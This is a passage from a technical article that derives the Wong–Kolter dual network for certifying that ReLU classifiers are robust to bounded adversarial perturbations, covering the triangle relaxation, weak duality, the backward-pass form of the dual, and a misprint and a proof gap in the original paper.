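# The Wong–Kolter dual network for bounding ReLU network verification problems

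## The verification problem and its linear relaxation

The Wong–Kolter dual network is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter the class a neural network assigns to it. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Wong and Kolter (2018) presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, after a first version had circulated in 2017. At the time, new attacks kept breaking image classifiers that researchers had hardened against known ones. Wong and Kolter wanted a guarantee that would hold against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented.

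Computing such a guarantee exactly takes a great deal of computation. Wong and Kolter therefore replaced each ReLU with a few linear inequalities that allow a slightly larger set of input-output pairs than the ReLU itself. The result is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum. One backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network computes such a solution, which is fast enough for the bound to be used in training.

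### Networks, perturbations and the question

A feedforward ReLU network with k layers computes

```
ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i      for i = 1, …, k−1
z_i     = max{ẑ_i, 0}        for i = 2, …, k−1
```

starting from the input z_1 = x. Each W_i is a linear operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution, and each b_i is a vector of constants. The hat marks a value before the ReLU, and z without a hat is the value after it. No ReLU follows the last layer. Its output ẑ_k holds the logits, one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

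An adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies very close to a correctly classified one. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see. Proving anything about such inputs requires a definition of "close". The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains all inputs x + Δ where no coordinate of Δ exceeds ε in absolute value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets an adversary lighten or darken each pixel independently by up to a tenth of the full range.

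As the input moves through this ball, the logits sweep out a set that Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope,

```
Z_ε(x) = { f_θ(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε },
```

where f_θ is the network with its parameters θ. The name is a little generous, because for a network with several layers the set is generally not convex. It is a patchwork of flat-sided pieces, one for each pattern of ReLUs that the ball can switch on and off.

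Verification asks whether any point of this set gives the wrong answer. Let y⋆ be the true class and t some rival, and let c be the vector with +1 in position y⋆, −1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. Then cᵀẑ_k is the true logit minus the rival logit, and the problem is to

```
minimise cᵀẑ_k   subject to   ẑ_k ∈ Z_ε(x).
```

If the minimum is positive for every rival class, the network misclassifies no input in the ball. A ten-class problem needs nine minimisations per image, one for each rival. Showing that all the minima are positive proves robustness for that image, even if their exact values are unknown.

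The standard measure of success is the certified error, which Wong and Kolter call "robust error". It is the share of test examples for which the method does not prove robustness. This share includes every misclassified example, because Δ = 0 already makes the margin negative for some rival class. No attack that stays inside the ball can raise the network's test error above the certified error.

### Why the exact answer is expensive

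All the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part clauses. A single ReLU can check a clause because 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of the three 0/1 inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

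Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of that proof. Katz and colleagues had proposed using an input to certify a solution, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written compactly. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of phases, which states whether each ReLU is active (ẑ ≥ 0, so z = ẑ) or inactive (ẑ < 0, so z = 0). Once the phases are fixed, the remaining constraints form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the hard part is choosing the phases. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, but it is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output if the layer's size is unbounded.

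A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, but in practice many units have only one possible phase. Activation bounds for a unit are proven numbers ℓ and u with ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u for every input in the ball. If ℓ ≥ 0, the unit is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the unit is called stable. Only an unstable unit, with ℓ < 0 < u, leaves a binary choice.

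Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built an exact verifier on this observation. They give each unstable unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and impose

```
z ≥ 0,   z ≥ ẑ,   z ≤ u·a,   z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a),   a ∈ {0, 1}.
```

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0, and setting a = 1 forces z = ẑ. A mixed-integer solver searches over the binary variables and, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

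Verification time depends heavily on the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with the same architecture, each with 4,804 ReLUs, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network trained with Wong and Kolter's method had about 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The other, trained on adversarial examples, had about 546 and took 136 seconds. Unstable units don't explain the whole difference, because the verifier could also rule out more rival classes in advance for the first network. Verifying that network on the full test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores. That is acceptable for a final evaluation but far too slow to repeat during training, where the weights change at every step.

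Exact verifiers have improved a great deal since, and the best ones now rely on bounds that are quick to compute, like those this method provides. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes fast linear bounds and splits the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose to settle it. For smaller networks, it uses mixed-integer programming. Every instance in the competition has a time limit, and an instance remains undecided if the verifier runs out of time.

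### Attacks bound the error from the other side

It is much cheaper to look for an adversarial example than to prove that none exists. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. The attack starts at a point in the ball and repeatedly updates

```
x ← Π( x + η · sgn(∇_x L) ),
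```

where L is the classification loss, η a step size and Π the projection back onto the ball. Each step moves every pixel a fixed distance in whichever direction raises the loss, then clips any pixel that has strayed too far from its original value.

Each successful PGD attack produces an adversarial example, so the error rate under PGD is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

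Tjeng and colleagues used an exact verifier to check how close PGD and Wong and Kolter's bound came to the true worst-case error. For a convolutional MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method at ε = 0.1, PGD produced an error of 4.11%, the exact worst-case error was 4.38%, and the certified error from the bound was 5.82%. On 10,000 test images, PGD therefore missed 27 that were vulnerable, and the bound failed to certify 144 that were robust. For a network of the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the PGD, exact and certified errors were 39.22%, 48.98% and 62.49%, so both the attack and the bound were much further from the exact error.

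The comparison puts the bound at a slight disadvantage. Tjeng and colleagues only allow perturbed images whose pixels stay between 0 and 1, whereas Wong and Kolter's formulation covers the whole ball, including impossible images with pixels darker than black. MNIST digits have large black backgrounds, so this difference could account for some of the 144, though the published figures don't show how many.

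### The triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter get a proof without searching over phases by enlarging the adversarial polytope to a convex set, one ReLU at a time.

Take an unstable unit with bounds ℓ < 0 < u. On this interval the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing both is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its two lower edges give z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. The upper edge is the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u−ℓ). Hence

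```
z ≥ 0,   z ≥ ẑ,   z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).
```

Wong and Kolter write the last inequality as −uẑ + (u−ℓ)z ≤ −uℓ. For a unit with ℓ = −1 and u = 3, an input of ẑ = 0 should produce 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 3/4. In general, the excess is largest at ẑ = 0, where it equals −uℓ/(u−ℓ), and the triangle's area is −uℓ/2. Halving both bounds cuts the area to a quarter, which is one reason the tightness of ℓ and u matters so much.

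Stable units need no triangle. An always-active unit satisfies z = ẑ and an always-inactive one satisfies z = 0, and both equations are already linear, so the relaxation loses nothing there. (The upper-edge formula is only meant for unstable units. With ℓ > 0 it would demand z ≤ 0 at ẑ = ℓ, where the true output is ℓ.)

The triangle relaxation comes from *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), where it was part of an exact solver. A search procedure fixed the phases of some units, and a linear program over the triangles of the others could show that this partial choice was infeasible, which ruled out all its extensions. Wong and Kolter credit Ehlers for the relaxation but use the linear program without the search.

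Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 in the mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle. The constraint z ≤ u·a implies a ≥ z/u, and substituting this into z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a) gives the triangle's upper edge. No convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) stresses that this optimality applies to one nonlinear constraint at a time, not to the network as a whole.

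With every ReLU relaxed, the full linear program is

```
minimise     cᵀẑ_k

subject to   ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i                 i = 1, …, k−1
             x − ε ≤ z_1 ≤ x + ε

and, for every unit j in layers i = 2, …, k−1:

  always inactive (u_{i,j} ≤ 0):     z_{i,j} = 0
  always active   (ℓ_{i,j} ≥ 0):     z_{i,j} = ẑ_{i,j}
  unstable (ℓ_{i,j} < 0 < u_{i,j}):  z_{i,j} ≥ 0
                                     z_{i,j} ≥ ẑ_{i,j}
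                                     (u_{i,j} − ℓ_{i,j}) z_{i,j} − u_{i,j} ẑ_{i,j} ≤ −u_{i,j} ℓ_{i,j}
```

The outputs ẑ_k that these constraints allow form the convex outer adversarial polytope. It contains the true adversarial polytope, because running the network on any input in the ball gives values that satisfy every constraint. The minimum over this larger set is therefore at most the true minimum, so a positive optimum proves robustness. A negative optimum is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may not be the network's output for any input in the ball.

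A small network shows how the linear relaxation can fail to verify a robust network. Let the input s range over [−1, 1], let two hidden units both compute max{s, 0}, with outputs z_a and z_b, and let the margin be m + z_a − z_b for some constant m. The two outputs always cancel, so the true margin is m everywhere. In the relaxed program each unit has its own triangle, with ℓ = −1 and u = 1, and no constraint makes the two outputs equal. The optimum is m − 1/2, attained at s = 0 with z_a = 0 and z_b = 1/2. For any m strictly between 0 and 1/2, the network is robust, but the linear program cannot prove it because its optimum is negative.

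In larger networks, the relaxation gets looser as more units become unstable. Wong and Kolter drew the true and relaxed polytopes for random networks with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. The two nearly coincided at ε = 0.05, but the relaxed polytope was much larger at ε = 0.25, because a bigger input ball makes more units unstable and widens each triangle.

### Weak duality

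Even the relaxed program need not be solved. Write it in the generic form "minimise pᵀv subject to Av ≤ d", where v collects all the variables, and an equation counts as two inequalities. Now choose any non-negative weights λ, one per constraint, such that Aᵀλ = −p. For every v that satisfies the constraints,

```
pᵀv = −λᵀAv ≥ −λᵀd.
```

The number −λᵀd is a lower bound on the objective. It does not depend on v, so we can compute it without knowing where the minimum lies. Weights that meet the two conditions are called dual feasible, and the dual problem is to find the dual feasible weights that give the highest bound. Weak duality states that this bound never exceeds the true minimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove it in one line in *Convex Optimization* and note that it also holds for non-convex problems.

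The two-unit network makes this concrete. Its constraints include z_a ≥ 0, z_a ≥ s and z_b ≤ (s + 1)/2. Give the first of them weight 1 − α and the second weight α, for any α between 0 and 1, and their sum says z_a ≥ αs. Subtracting the limit on z_b leaves

```
m + z_a − z_b ≥ m − 1/2 + (α − 1/2)s ≥ m − 1/2 − |α − 1/2|.
```

The best choice, α = 1/2, recovers the linear program's optimum of m − 1/2. When m = 0.8, this lower bound is 0.3. Choosing α = 0.4 reduces it to 0.2, which still proves robustness because it is positive. Choosing α = 0 gives −0.2, which is a valid bound but doesn't prove robustness. Wong and Kolter's dual network has an α of this kind at every unstable unit, where it is the slope of the line used as the ReLU's lower bound.

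### Two obstacles

Wong and Kolter named two things that still stood between this linear program and a practical method.

One difficulty is the number of linear programs. Each example needs a separate program for each rival class, and each program has a variable for every activation in the network. Evaluating the MNIST test set once means solving 90,000 programs. Training on the 60,000 training images for 100 passes, as Wong and Kolter did, would mean solving 54 million, with the network's weights changing slightly along the way. Weak duality suggests a way to avoid solving them, provided that one can quickly find dual feasible solutions that give reasonably good bounds.

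The other obstacle is that the triangles require the bounds ℓ and u in advance. Any valid bounds give a valid program, but loose bounds enlarge the triangles, make some stable units count as unstable, and loosen the bounds of every later layer. Finding the best possible bound on a hidden unit is itself a verification problem, with that unit's value as the objective instead of the margin. As Salman and colleagues point out, a practical network can have millions of units, and therefore millions of these subproblems to solve before the main problem can be written down.

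## The dual linear program as a backward pass

Theorem 1 of Wong and Kolter addresses the large number of linear programs by showing how to write down dual feasible solutions directly, each with about as much computation as one backward pass. The theorem takes the activation bounds ℓ and u of every hidden unit as given. Its proof uses a weighted sum of constraints, as in the two-unit network, but applies it to a network of any depth.

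### A multiplier for every constraint

To form the Lagrangian of the program, we write each inequality constraint as "expression ≤ 0" and each equation as "expression = 0". We then multiply each expression by a weight, called its multiplier, and add the products to the objective cᵀẑ_k. Wong and Kolter name the multipliers as follows.

| Constraint | Multiplier | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| ẑ_{i+1} − W_i z_i − b_i = 0 | ν_{i+1} | any |
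| z_1 − x − ε ≤ 0 | ξ⁺ | ≥ 0 |
| −z_1 + x − ε ≤ 0 | ξ⁻ | ≥ 0 |
| −z ≤ 0 | μ | ≥ 0 |
| ẑ − z ≤ 0 | τ | ≥ 0 |
| (u−ℓ)z − uẑ + uℓ ≤ 0 | λ | ≥ 0 |

The multipliers μ, τ and λ correspond to the three edges of the triangle, so they exist only at unstable units. At a stable unit, z equals either 0 or ẑ, so one can substitute that value directly.

As in the argument for weak duality, the Lagrangian is at most cᵀẑ_k at every point that satisfies the constraints. It is also linear in the variables z and ẑ. If the multipliers make every coefficient of these variables zero, the Lagrangian is a constant, which is a lower bound on cᵀẑ_k over the convex outer adversarial polytope. If any coefficient is nonzero, the Lagrangian is unbounded below, so the multipliers give no finite lower bound.

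### Setting the coefficients to zero

Written out, with the unit's subscripts dropped in the last line, the Lagrangian is

```
cᵀẑ_k + Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} ν_{i+1}ᵀ(ẑ_{i+1} − W_i z_i − b_i)

      + ξ⁺ᵀ(z_1 − x − ε) + ξ⁻ᵀ(−z_1 + x − ε)

      + Σ_{unstable units} [ −μz + τ(ẑ − z) + λ((u−ℓ)z − uẑ + uℓ) ].
```

The logits ẑ_k appear in the objective with coefficient c and in the last-layer equation with coefficient ν_k, so the two terms cancel only if ν_k = −c.

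A hidden value z_{i,j} feeds the next layer, and the equation for that layer gives it the coefficient −(W_iᵀν_{i+1})_j. Wong and Kolter abbreviate W_iᵀν_{i+1} as ν̂_i. What else z_{i,j} has to balance depends on the type of unit:

- At an always-inactive unit, z is zero and drops out. Its partner ẑ occurs only in its own layer equation, with coefficient ν, so ν = 0.
- At an always-active unit, z and ẑ are the same variable. Its total coefficient is ν − ν̂, so ν = ν̂.
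- At an unstable unit, z and ẑ are separate variables. The coefficient of z vanishes if (u−ℓ)λ − μ − τ = ν̂, and that of ẑ vanishes if ν = uλ − τ.

At the input, z_1 occurs in the first layer equation and in the two box constraints, which gives ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂_1. Collecting the constants that remain gives the dual linear program:

```
maximise    −Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i − (x+ε)ᵀξ⁺ + (x−ε)ᵀξ⁻ + Σ_{unstable units} uℓλ

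subject to  ν_k = −c
            ν̂_i = W_iᵀν_{i+1}                    i = k−1, …, 1
            ν = 0                                always-inactive units
            ν = ν̂                                always-active units
            (u−ℓ)λ − μ − τ = ν̂,  ν = uλ − τ      unstable units
            ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂_1
            λ, μ, τ, ξ⁺, ξ⁻ ≥ 0.
```

### From multipliers to a network

The dual constraints can be worked through layer by layer from the output to the input. Once ν_{i+1} is known, multiplying it by W_iᵀ gives ν̂_i, which then determines ν_i except at unstable units, where there is a choice.

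Write [a]₊ for max{a, 0} and [a]₋ for max{−a, 0}, so that a = [a]₊ − [a]₋. At an unstable unit, ν̂ has to equal the difference between two non-negative quantities, (u−ℓ)λ and μ + τ. Wong and Kolter let the positive part of ν̂ go to λ and the negative part to the other two:

```
(u−ℓ)λ = [ν̂]₊          μ + τ = [ν̂]₋.
```

If ν̂ is positive, then λ = ν̂/(u−ℓ) and μ = τ = 0, which gives ν = uν̂/(u−ℓ). If ν̂ is negative, then λ = 0, and [ν̂]₋ must be divided between μ and τ. Let α be the share that goes to τ. Then τ = α[ν̂]₋, μ = (1−α)[ν̂]₋ and ν = −α[ν̂]₋. Any α from 0 to 1 is allowed, because it keeps both multipliers non-negative.

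The input multipliers work the same way, with ξ⁺ = [ν̂_1]₊ and ξ⁻ = [ν̂_1]₋. This choice is always the best one because adding the same amount s to both multipliers of one pixel would leave their difference unchanged and lower the bound by 2εs.

Together these choices give the dual network:

```
ν_k = −c

ν̂_i = W_iᵀν_{i+1}                                 i = k−1, …, 1

          0                                       always inactive
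ν_{i,j} = ν̂_{i,j}                                 always active
          u_{i,j}/(u_{i,j}−ℓ_{i,j}) · [ν̂_{i,j}]₊ − α_{i,j}[ν̂_{i,j}]₋      unstable

i = k−1, …, 2
```

Substituting the same choices into the dual objective turns the two box terms into −xᵀν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The term uℓλ becomes uℓ[ν̂]₊/(u−ℓ), which equals ℓ[ν]₊. The result is

```
J_ε(x, ν) = −Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i − xᵀν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ + Σ_{i=2}^{k−1} Σ_{j unstable} ℓ_{i,j}[ν_{i,j}]₊.
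```

Wong and Kolter write g_θ(c, α) for the output of the dual network, and their Theorem 1 states that the dual of the relaxed program is to maximise J_ε(x, g_θ(c, α)) over all α between 0 and 1. A certificate needs less than that. Every choice of α gives multipliers that satisfy the dual constraints, so by weak duality

```
J_ε(x, g_θ(c, α))  ≤  optimum of the relaxed program  ≤  true minimum of cᵀẑ_k.
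```

If J is positive for any α at all, no input in the ball can make the rival class win.

### What J adds up

The dual variables have a direct meaning in terms of the original network. Running backwards, the method maintains a linear lower bound on the margin, in which −ν_i holds the coefficients of ẑ_i and −ν̂_i the coefficients of z_i. At the output this is an identity, since cᵀẑ_k = −ν_kᵀẑ_k. Passing through a linear layer loses nothing either:

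```
−ν_{i+1}ᵀẑ_{i+1} = −ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i − ν̂_iᵀz_i.
```

The loss occurs at the unstable units. If ν̂ is positive, z has a negative coefficient in the running bound, so the worst case is a large z and the method uses the upper line of the triangle:

```
−ν̂z ≥ −ν̂ · u(ẑ−ℓ)/(u−ℓ) = −νẑ + ℓν.
```

If ν̂ is negative, the worst case is a small z, and the lower line z ≥ αẑ gives −ν̂z ≥ −αν̂ẑ = −νẑ. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states this step as a lemma about a single ReLU layer. In the lemma, an unstable unit gets slope α and no constant if its coefficient is non-negative, and slope u/(u−ℓ) and constant −uℓ/(u−ℓ) if the coefficient is negative.

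In this reading of J, the sum of −ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i collects the constants that the linear layers add during the backward pass. The term −xᵀν̂_1 is the contribution of the unperturbed input, and ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ is the most that an adversary can lower the linear bound by changing each pixel by up to ε. The term ℓ[ν]₊ comes from the constant in the upper line and is never positive.

That last sum measures only part of the loss from the relaxation. A unit with negative ν̂ adds nothing to it, because the line z = αẑ passes through the origin, but that line still lies below the ReLU almost everywhere. The resulting loss affects the other terms through the values of ν that the unit passes back.

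When every unit is stable over the ball, the network is affine there and the bound is exact. The first two terms of J add up to the margin cᵀf_θ(x) at the centre, and the minimum margin over the ball is cᵀf_θ(x) − ε‖ν̂_1‖₁, attained at x + ε·sgn(ν̂_1).

The two-unit network, with its margin m + z_a − z_b, provides a check on the signs. In the present notation it has x = 0, ε = 1 and c = 1, and the backward pass runs:

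```
ν_3 = −1
ν̂_a = −1,    ν̂_b = 1
ν_a = −α,    ν_b = 1/2
ν̂_1 = 1/2 − α

J = m − |1/2 − α| − 1/2.
```

This is the bound found earlier by adding constraints by hand. Unit a has a negative ν̂ and uses only its lower constraints, while unit b has a positive ν̂ and uses only its upper line. Unit b also has an α, but its value does not affect the bound.

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) derives a different dual of the relaxed program and proves in its appendix that this dual gives exactly Wong and Kolter's bound when its multipliers are taken from their solution.

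Only the final step of the backward pass uses the shape of the input region. If the adversary may instead choose any Δ with ‖Δ‖_p ≤ ε, the lowest value of −ν̂_1ᵀ(x + Δ) is −xᵀν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. Wong and Kolter note that replacing the ℓ1 norm in J with this dual norm is the only change the formula needs. The dual norm is the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean ball and the largest absolute entry for an ℓ1 ball. The bounds ℓ and u must be valid for the new ball, so they will usually differ.

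### The comparison with backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. The dual network performs nearly the same operations as backpropagation applied to −cᵀẑ_k, the rival logit minus the true one.

| Step | Backpropagation at the input x | Dual network over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the logits | gradient −c | ν_k = −c |
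| Linear layer i | multiply by W_iᵀ | multiply by W_iᵀ |
| Unit inactive on the whole ball | multiply by 0 | multiply by 0 |
| Unit active on the whole ball | multiply by 1 | multiply by 1 |
| Unstable unit | multiply by 0 or 1, depending on the sign of ẑ at x | multiply by u/(u−ℓ) if ν̂ > 0, or by α if ν̂ < 0 |
| End at the input | gradient with respect to x | ν̂_1, which enters J |

The vector ν_i corresponds to the gradient with respect to ẑ_i, the value before the ReLU, and ν̂_i to the gradient with respect to z_i, the value after it, so the hats are swapped. Wong and Kolter chose the notation to match the dual network, which computes ν̂_i first and then uses it to compute ν_i.

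The dual network differs from backpropagation only in the row for unstable units. There, the factor depends on the sign of the value coming back from the output, whereas in backpropagation the factor at a ReLU depends only on the forward pass. Wong and Kolter describe the operation as a type of leaky ReLU, which is a ReLU with a non-zero slope for negative inputs. The slope on the positive side is u/(u−ℓ), a number between 0 and 1, and the slope on the negative side is α.

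Changing c can change the sign of ν̂, so different rival classes can have different factors at the same unit. Backpropagation at a fixed input is linear in the vector it starts from, but the dual network generally is not. The dual network becomes linear if α = u/(u−ℓ) at every unstable unit, because the two slopes then coincide. Wong and Kolter use this value in practice.

The dual network also has no bias vectors. The biases b_i of the original network appear only in J, as inner products with the vectors ν_{i+1} that the backward pass already computes. Given ℓ and u, computing a bound for one rival class therefore takes one multiplication by each W_iᵀ, some elementwise scaling and a few sums.

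### Which constraint α weighs

For an unstable unit, Wong and Kolter's appendix proof of the theorem misprints the condition for the coefficient of ẑ as ν = uλ − μ. The Lagrangian gives ν = uλ − τ. The multiplier μ belongs to the constraint z ≥ 0, which doesn't contain ẑ, so μ cannot affect that coefficient. The misprint is already in the November 2017 version.

The theorem still holds because it requires only that [ν̂]₋ be multiplied by some number between 0 and 1. That number has the same range whether it is the share of τ or the share of μ, so the dual network and J do not change.

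The interpretation of α does depend on it. With τ in the formula, α = 0 puts all the weight on z ≥ 0 and α = 1 puts all of it on z ≥ ẑ, so α is the slope of the ReLU's linear lower bound. Someone who followed the printed formula would conclude the reverse, that α = 0 puts all the weight on z ≥ ẑ. At a unit with ν̂ = −1, that reading would set τ = 1 and ν = 0. The coefficient of ẑ, which is ν + τ − uλ, would then be 1 instead of 0, and these multipliers would prove no bound. Salman and colleagues also identify α as the slope of the lower bound when they recover Theorem 1 from their own framework.

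### When upper and lower constraints are both tight

The proof also needs to justify setting (u−ℓ)λ to the positive part of ν̂ and μ + τ to the negative part. The dual constraints fix only the difference between these two quantities, so both could be larger by the same amount.

Wong and Kolter conclude from complementary slackness that either λ or μ + τ is zero at the optimum. By complementary slackness, a multiplier in an optimal solution of a linear program can be positive only if its constraint is tight, meaning that it holds with equality. They argue that the upper line and a lower constraint cannot both be tight, because ẑ would then have to lie outside its bounds.

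But the upper line does meet the lower edges, at two corners of the triangle. At ẑ = ℓ it meets z ≥ 0, and at ẑ = u it meets z ≥ ẑ. Neither point lies outside the bounds, and optimal solutions can easily end up there. Take a single hidden unit z = max{s, 0} with s in [−1, 1] and the margin m − z. The minimum is m − 1, at s = 1, where z = ẑ = u. The dual program for this network has a whole family of optimal solutions,

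```
λ = 1/2 + δ,    τ = 2δ,    μ = 0,    ν = 1/2 − δ        for 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1/2,
```

and each of them gives the bound m − 1. All but the one with δ = 0 have positive λ and positive τ, contrary to the claim. The one with δ = 0 is the dual network's solution, and it happens to be just as good.

An exchange argument explains this. In any dual feasible solution where λ and τ are both positive at some unstable unit, we can lower λ by a small amount δ and τ by (u−ℓ)δ. This leaves ν̂ unchanged, so nothing changes in the later layers. The term uℓλ in the objective rises by −uℓδ, which is a gain because ℓ is negative. But ν = uλ − τ also rises, by −ℓδ, so we have to adjust the multipliers of the earlier layers to match.

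The loss from this adjustment depends on what the earlier layers imply about ẑ. Raising ν by −ℓδ adds the term ℓδẑ to the expression that the earlier constraints must bound from below. If those constraints imply ẑ ≤ u, this term is at least uℓδ, so the bound falls by at most −uℓδ, which is no more than the gain. Some weighted sum of the earlier constraints proves ẑ ≤ u, and adding −ℓδ times its weights to the existing multipliers gives the adjusted ones.

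The argument for μ is symmetric. Lowering λ by δ and μ by (u−ℓ)δ again gains −uℓδ, but now ν falls by uδ. The earlier constraints then have to bound an extra uδẑ. If they imply ẑ ≥ ℓ, this term is at least uℓδ, so the loss again cannot exceed the gain.

The exchange can be applied to a whole network by working from the last hidden layer towards the input. At each unstable unit, the exchange continues until either λ or μ + τ is zero. The adjustments affect only earlier layers, so they don't change units that have already been processed. The final multipliers have exactly the form that the dual network produces for some α, and the bound is at least as good as the original one.

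Because a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, applying the argument to an optimal dual solution shows that some choice of α attains the optimum of the relaxed program. The argument does not provide a way to find that α. Wong and Kolter point out that maximising J over α is not a convex problem, so gradient methods are not guaranteed to reach the maximum, although the value of J at every step is a valid bound.

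### Activation bounds from elsewhere

The exchange requires that the constraints of the earlier layers imply ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u. Wong and Kolter's activation bounds always meet this condition because each layer's ℓ and u come from applying the same dual bound to the relaxed constraints of the layers before it. By weak duality, the resulting bounds are never tighter than what those constraints imply.

Bounds from a stronger method can violate the condition. For instance, an exact solver may prove a tighter bound on ẑ than the earlier layers' triangles imply. The triangle built from that bound then further restricts ẑ, because its upper line and lower edges together imply ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u. The dual network cannot make full use of this restriction, because it never assigns nonzero multipliers to both the upper line and a lower edge of the same triangle.

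A small extension of the two-unit network shows the effect. Let there be two inputs, s and t, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer contains z_a and z_b, both computing max{s, 0}, and a third unit computing max{t + 1, 0}, which is always active and equals t + 1. A unit h in the second hidden layer receives

```
ẑ_h = z_a − z_b + (t + 1) − 1,
```

and the margin is m − z_h. In the real network z_a and z_b cancel, so ẑ_h = t, its true range is [−1, 1], and the true minimum of the margin is m − 1. The triangles of a and b, however, let z_a − z_b go as far as 1/2 in either direction. The constraints of the first layer therefore imply only −3/2 ≤ ẑ_h ≤ 3/2.

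Suppose an exact solver gives ℓ = −1 and u = 1 for unit h. The relaxed program then contains z_h ≤ (ẑ_h + 1)/2 and z_h ≥ ẑ_h. Together these constraints force z_h ≤ 1, so the optimum is m − 1, which is the true minimum. In the dual network, ν̂_h = 1 is positive, so all the weight goes to the upper line. The first layer allows ẑ_h = 3/2, where that line allows z_h = 5/4, so the best bound over all α is m − 5/4. With m = 1.1, the linear program's bound is 0.1, which proves robustness, while the dual network's best bound is −0.15, which does not. The dual solution that attains the linear program's bound, which the dual network misses, puts weight on both constraints, with λ = 1 and τ = 1.

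The tighter limits still helped, since both the linear program and the dual network would have given m − 3/2 with the limits of ±3/2 that the first layer implies. The bound was always valid, because every α yields feasible multipliers however ℓ and u are obtained. Only the claim that the best α matches the linear program fails.

Salman and colleagues published an exchange argument that avoids this condition. They keep ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u as an explicit restriction, so the Lagrangian is minimised only over that interval. The upper bound on the ReLU is never below the lower bound there, so reducing the multipliers on both by the same amount never lowers the minimum, whatever the earlier layers imply. However, the coefficient of ẑ no longer has to be zero, so ν becomes a free variable at every unstable unit, and a formula in terms of α no longer covers all its possible values. Salman and colleagues recover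 Theorem 1 by choosing each ν to maximise its own unit's contribution, without regard to the earlier layers. This choice, which they call greedy, causes the lost quarter in the example above.

The issue matters most in branch and bound, the search in which exact verifiers split an unstable unit into the cases ẑ ≥ 0 and ẑ < 0. The earlier layers usually do not imply the new condition on ẑ in each case. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that the dual can usually omit the constraints ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u, except where they express such a split. Wang and colleagues give each split its own non-negative multiplier β, which the backward pass adds to or subtracts from the coefficient of ẑ at the split unit. They prove that also optimising over these multipliers is equivalent to solving the linear program with the split constraints. For unit h, a multiplier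 of 1/2 on the constraint ẑ_h ≤ 1 likewise cancels the 1/2 that the upper line passes back, which raises the bound from m − 5/4 to m − 1.

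## The choice of slopes and the same bound from other methods

Any α between 0 and 1 at each unstable unit gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u−ℓ) at every such unit, without searching for better values, and describe the resulting fixed-slope bound as reasonably tight in practice. They choose this value because it makes the backward pass linear and because a second derivation of the dual seems to favour it. The first reason is sound, but the second derivation does not single out this value.

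### A linear backward pass

With the fixed slope, every layer of ReLUs acts on the backward pass as a diagonal matrix D_i, with entries 0 for always-inactive units, 1 for always-active units and u/(u−ℓ) for unstable ones. Since ν_i = D_i ν̂_i, the whole backward pass is a product of matrices:

```
ν̂_i = −W_iᵀ D_{i+1} W_{i+1}ᵀ ⋯ D_{k−1} W_{k−1}ᵀ c.
```

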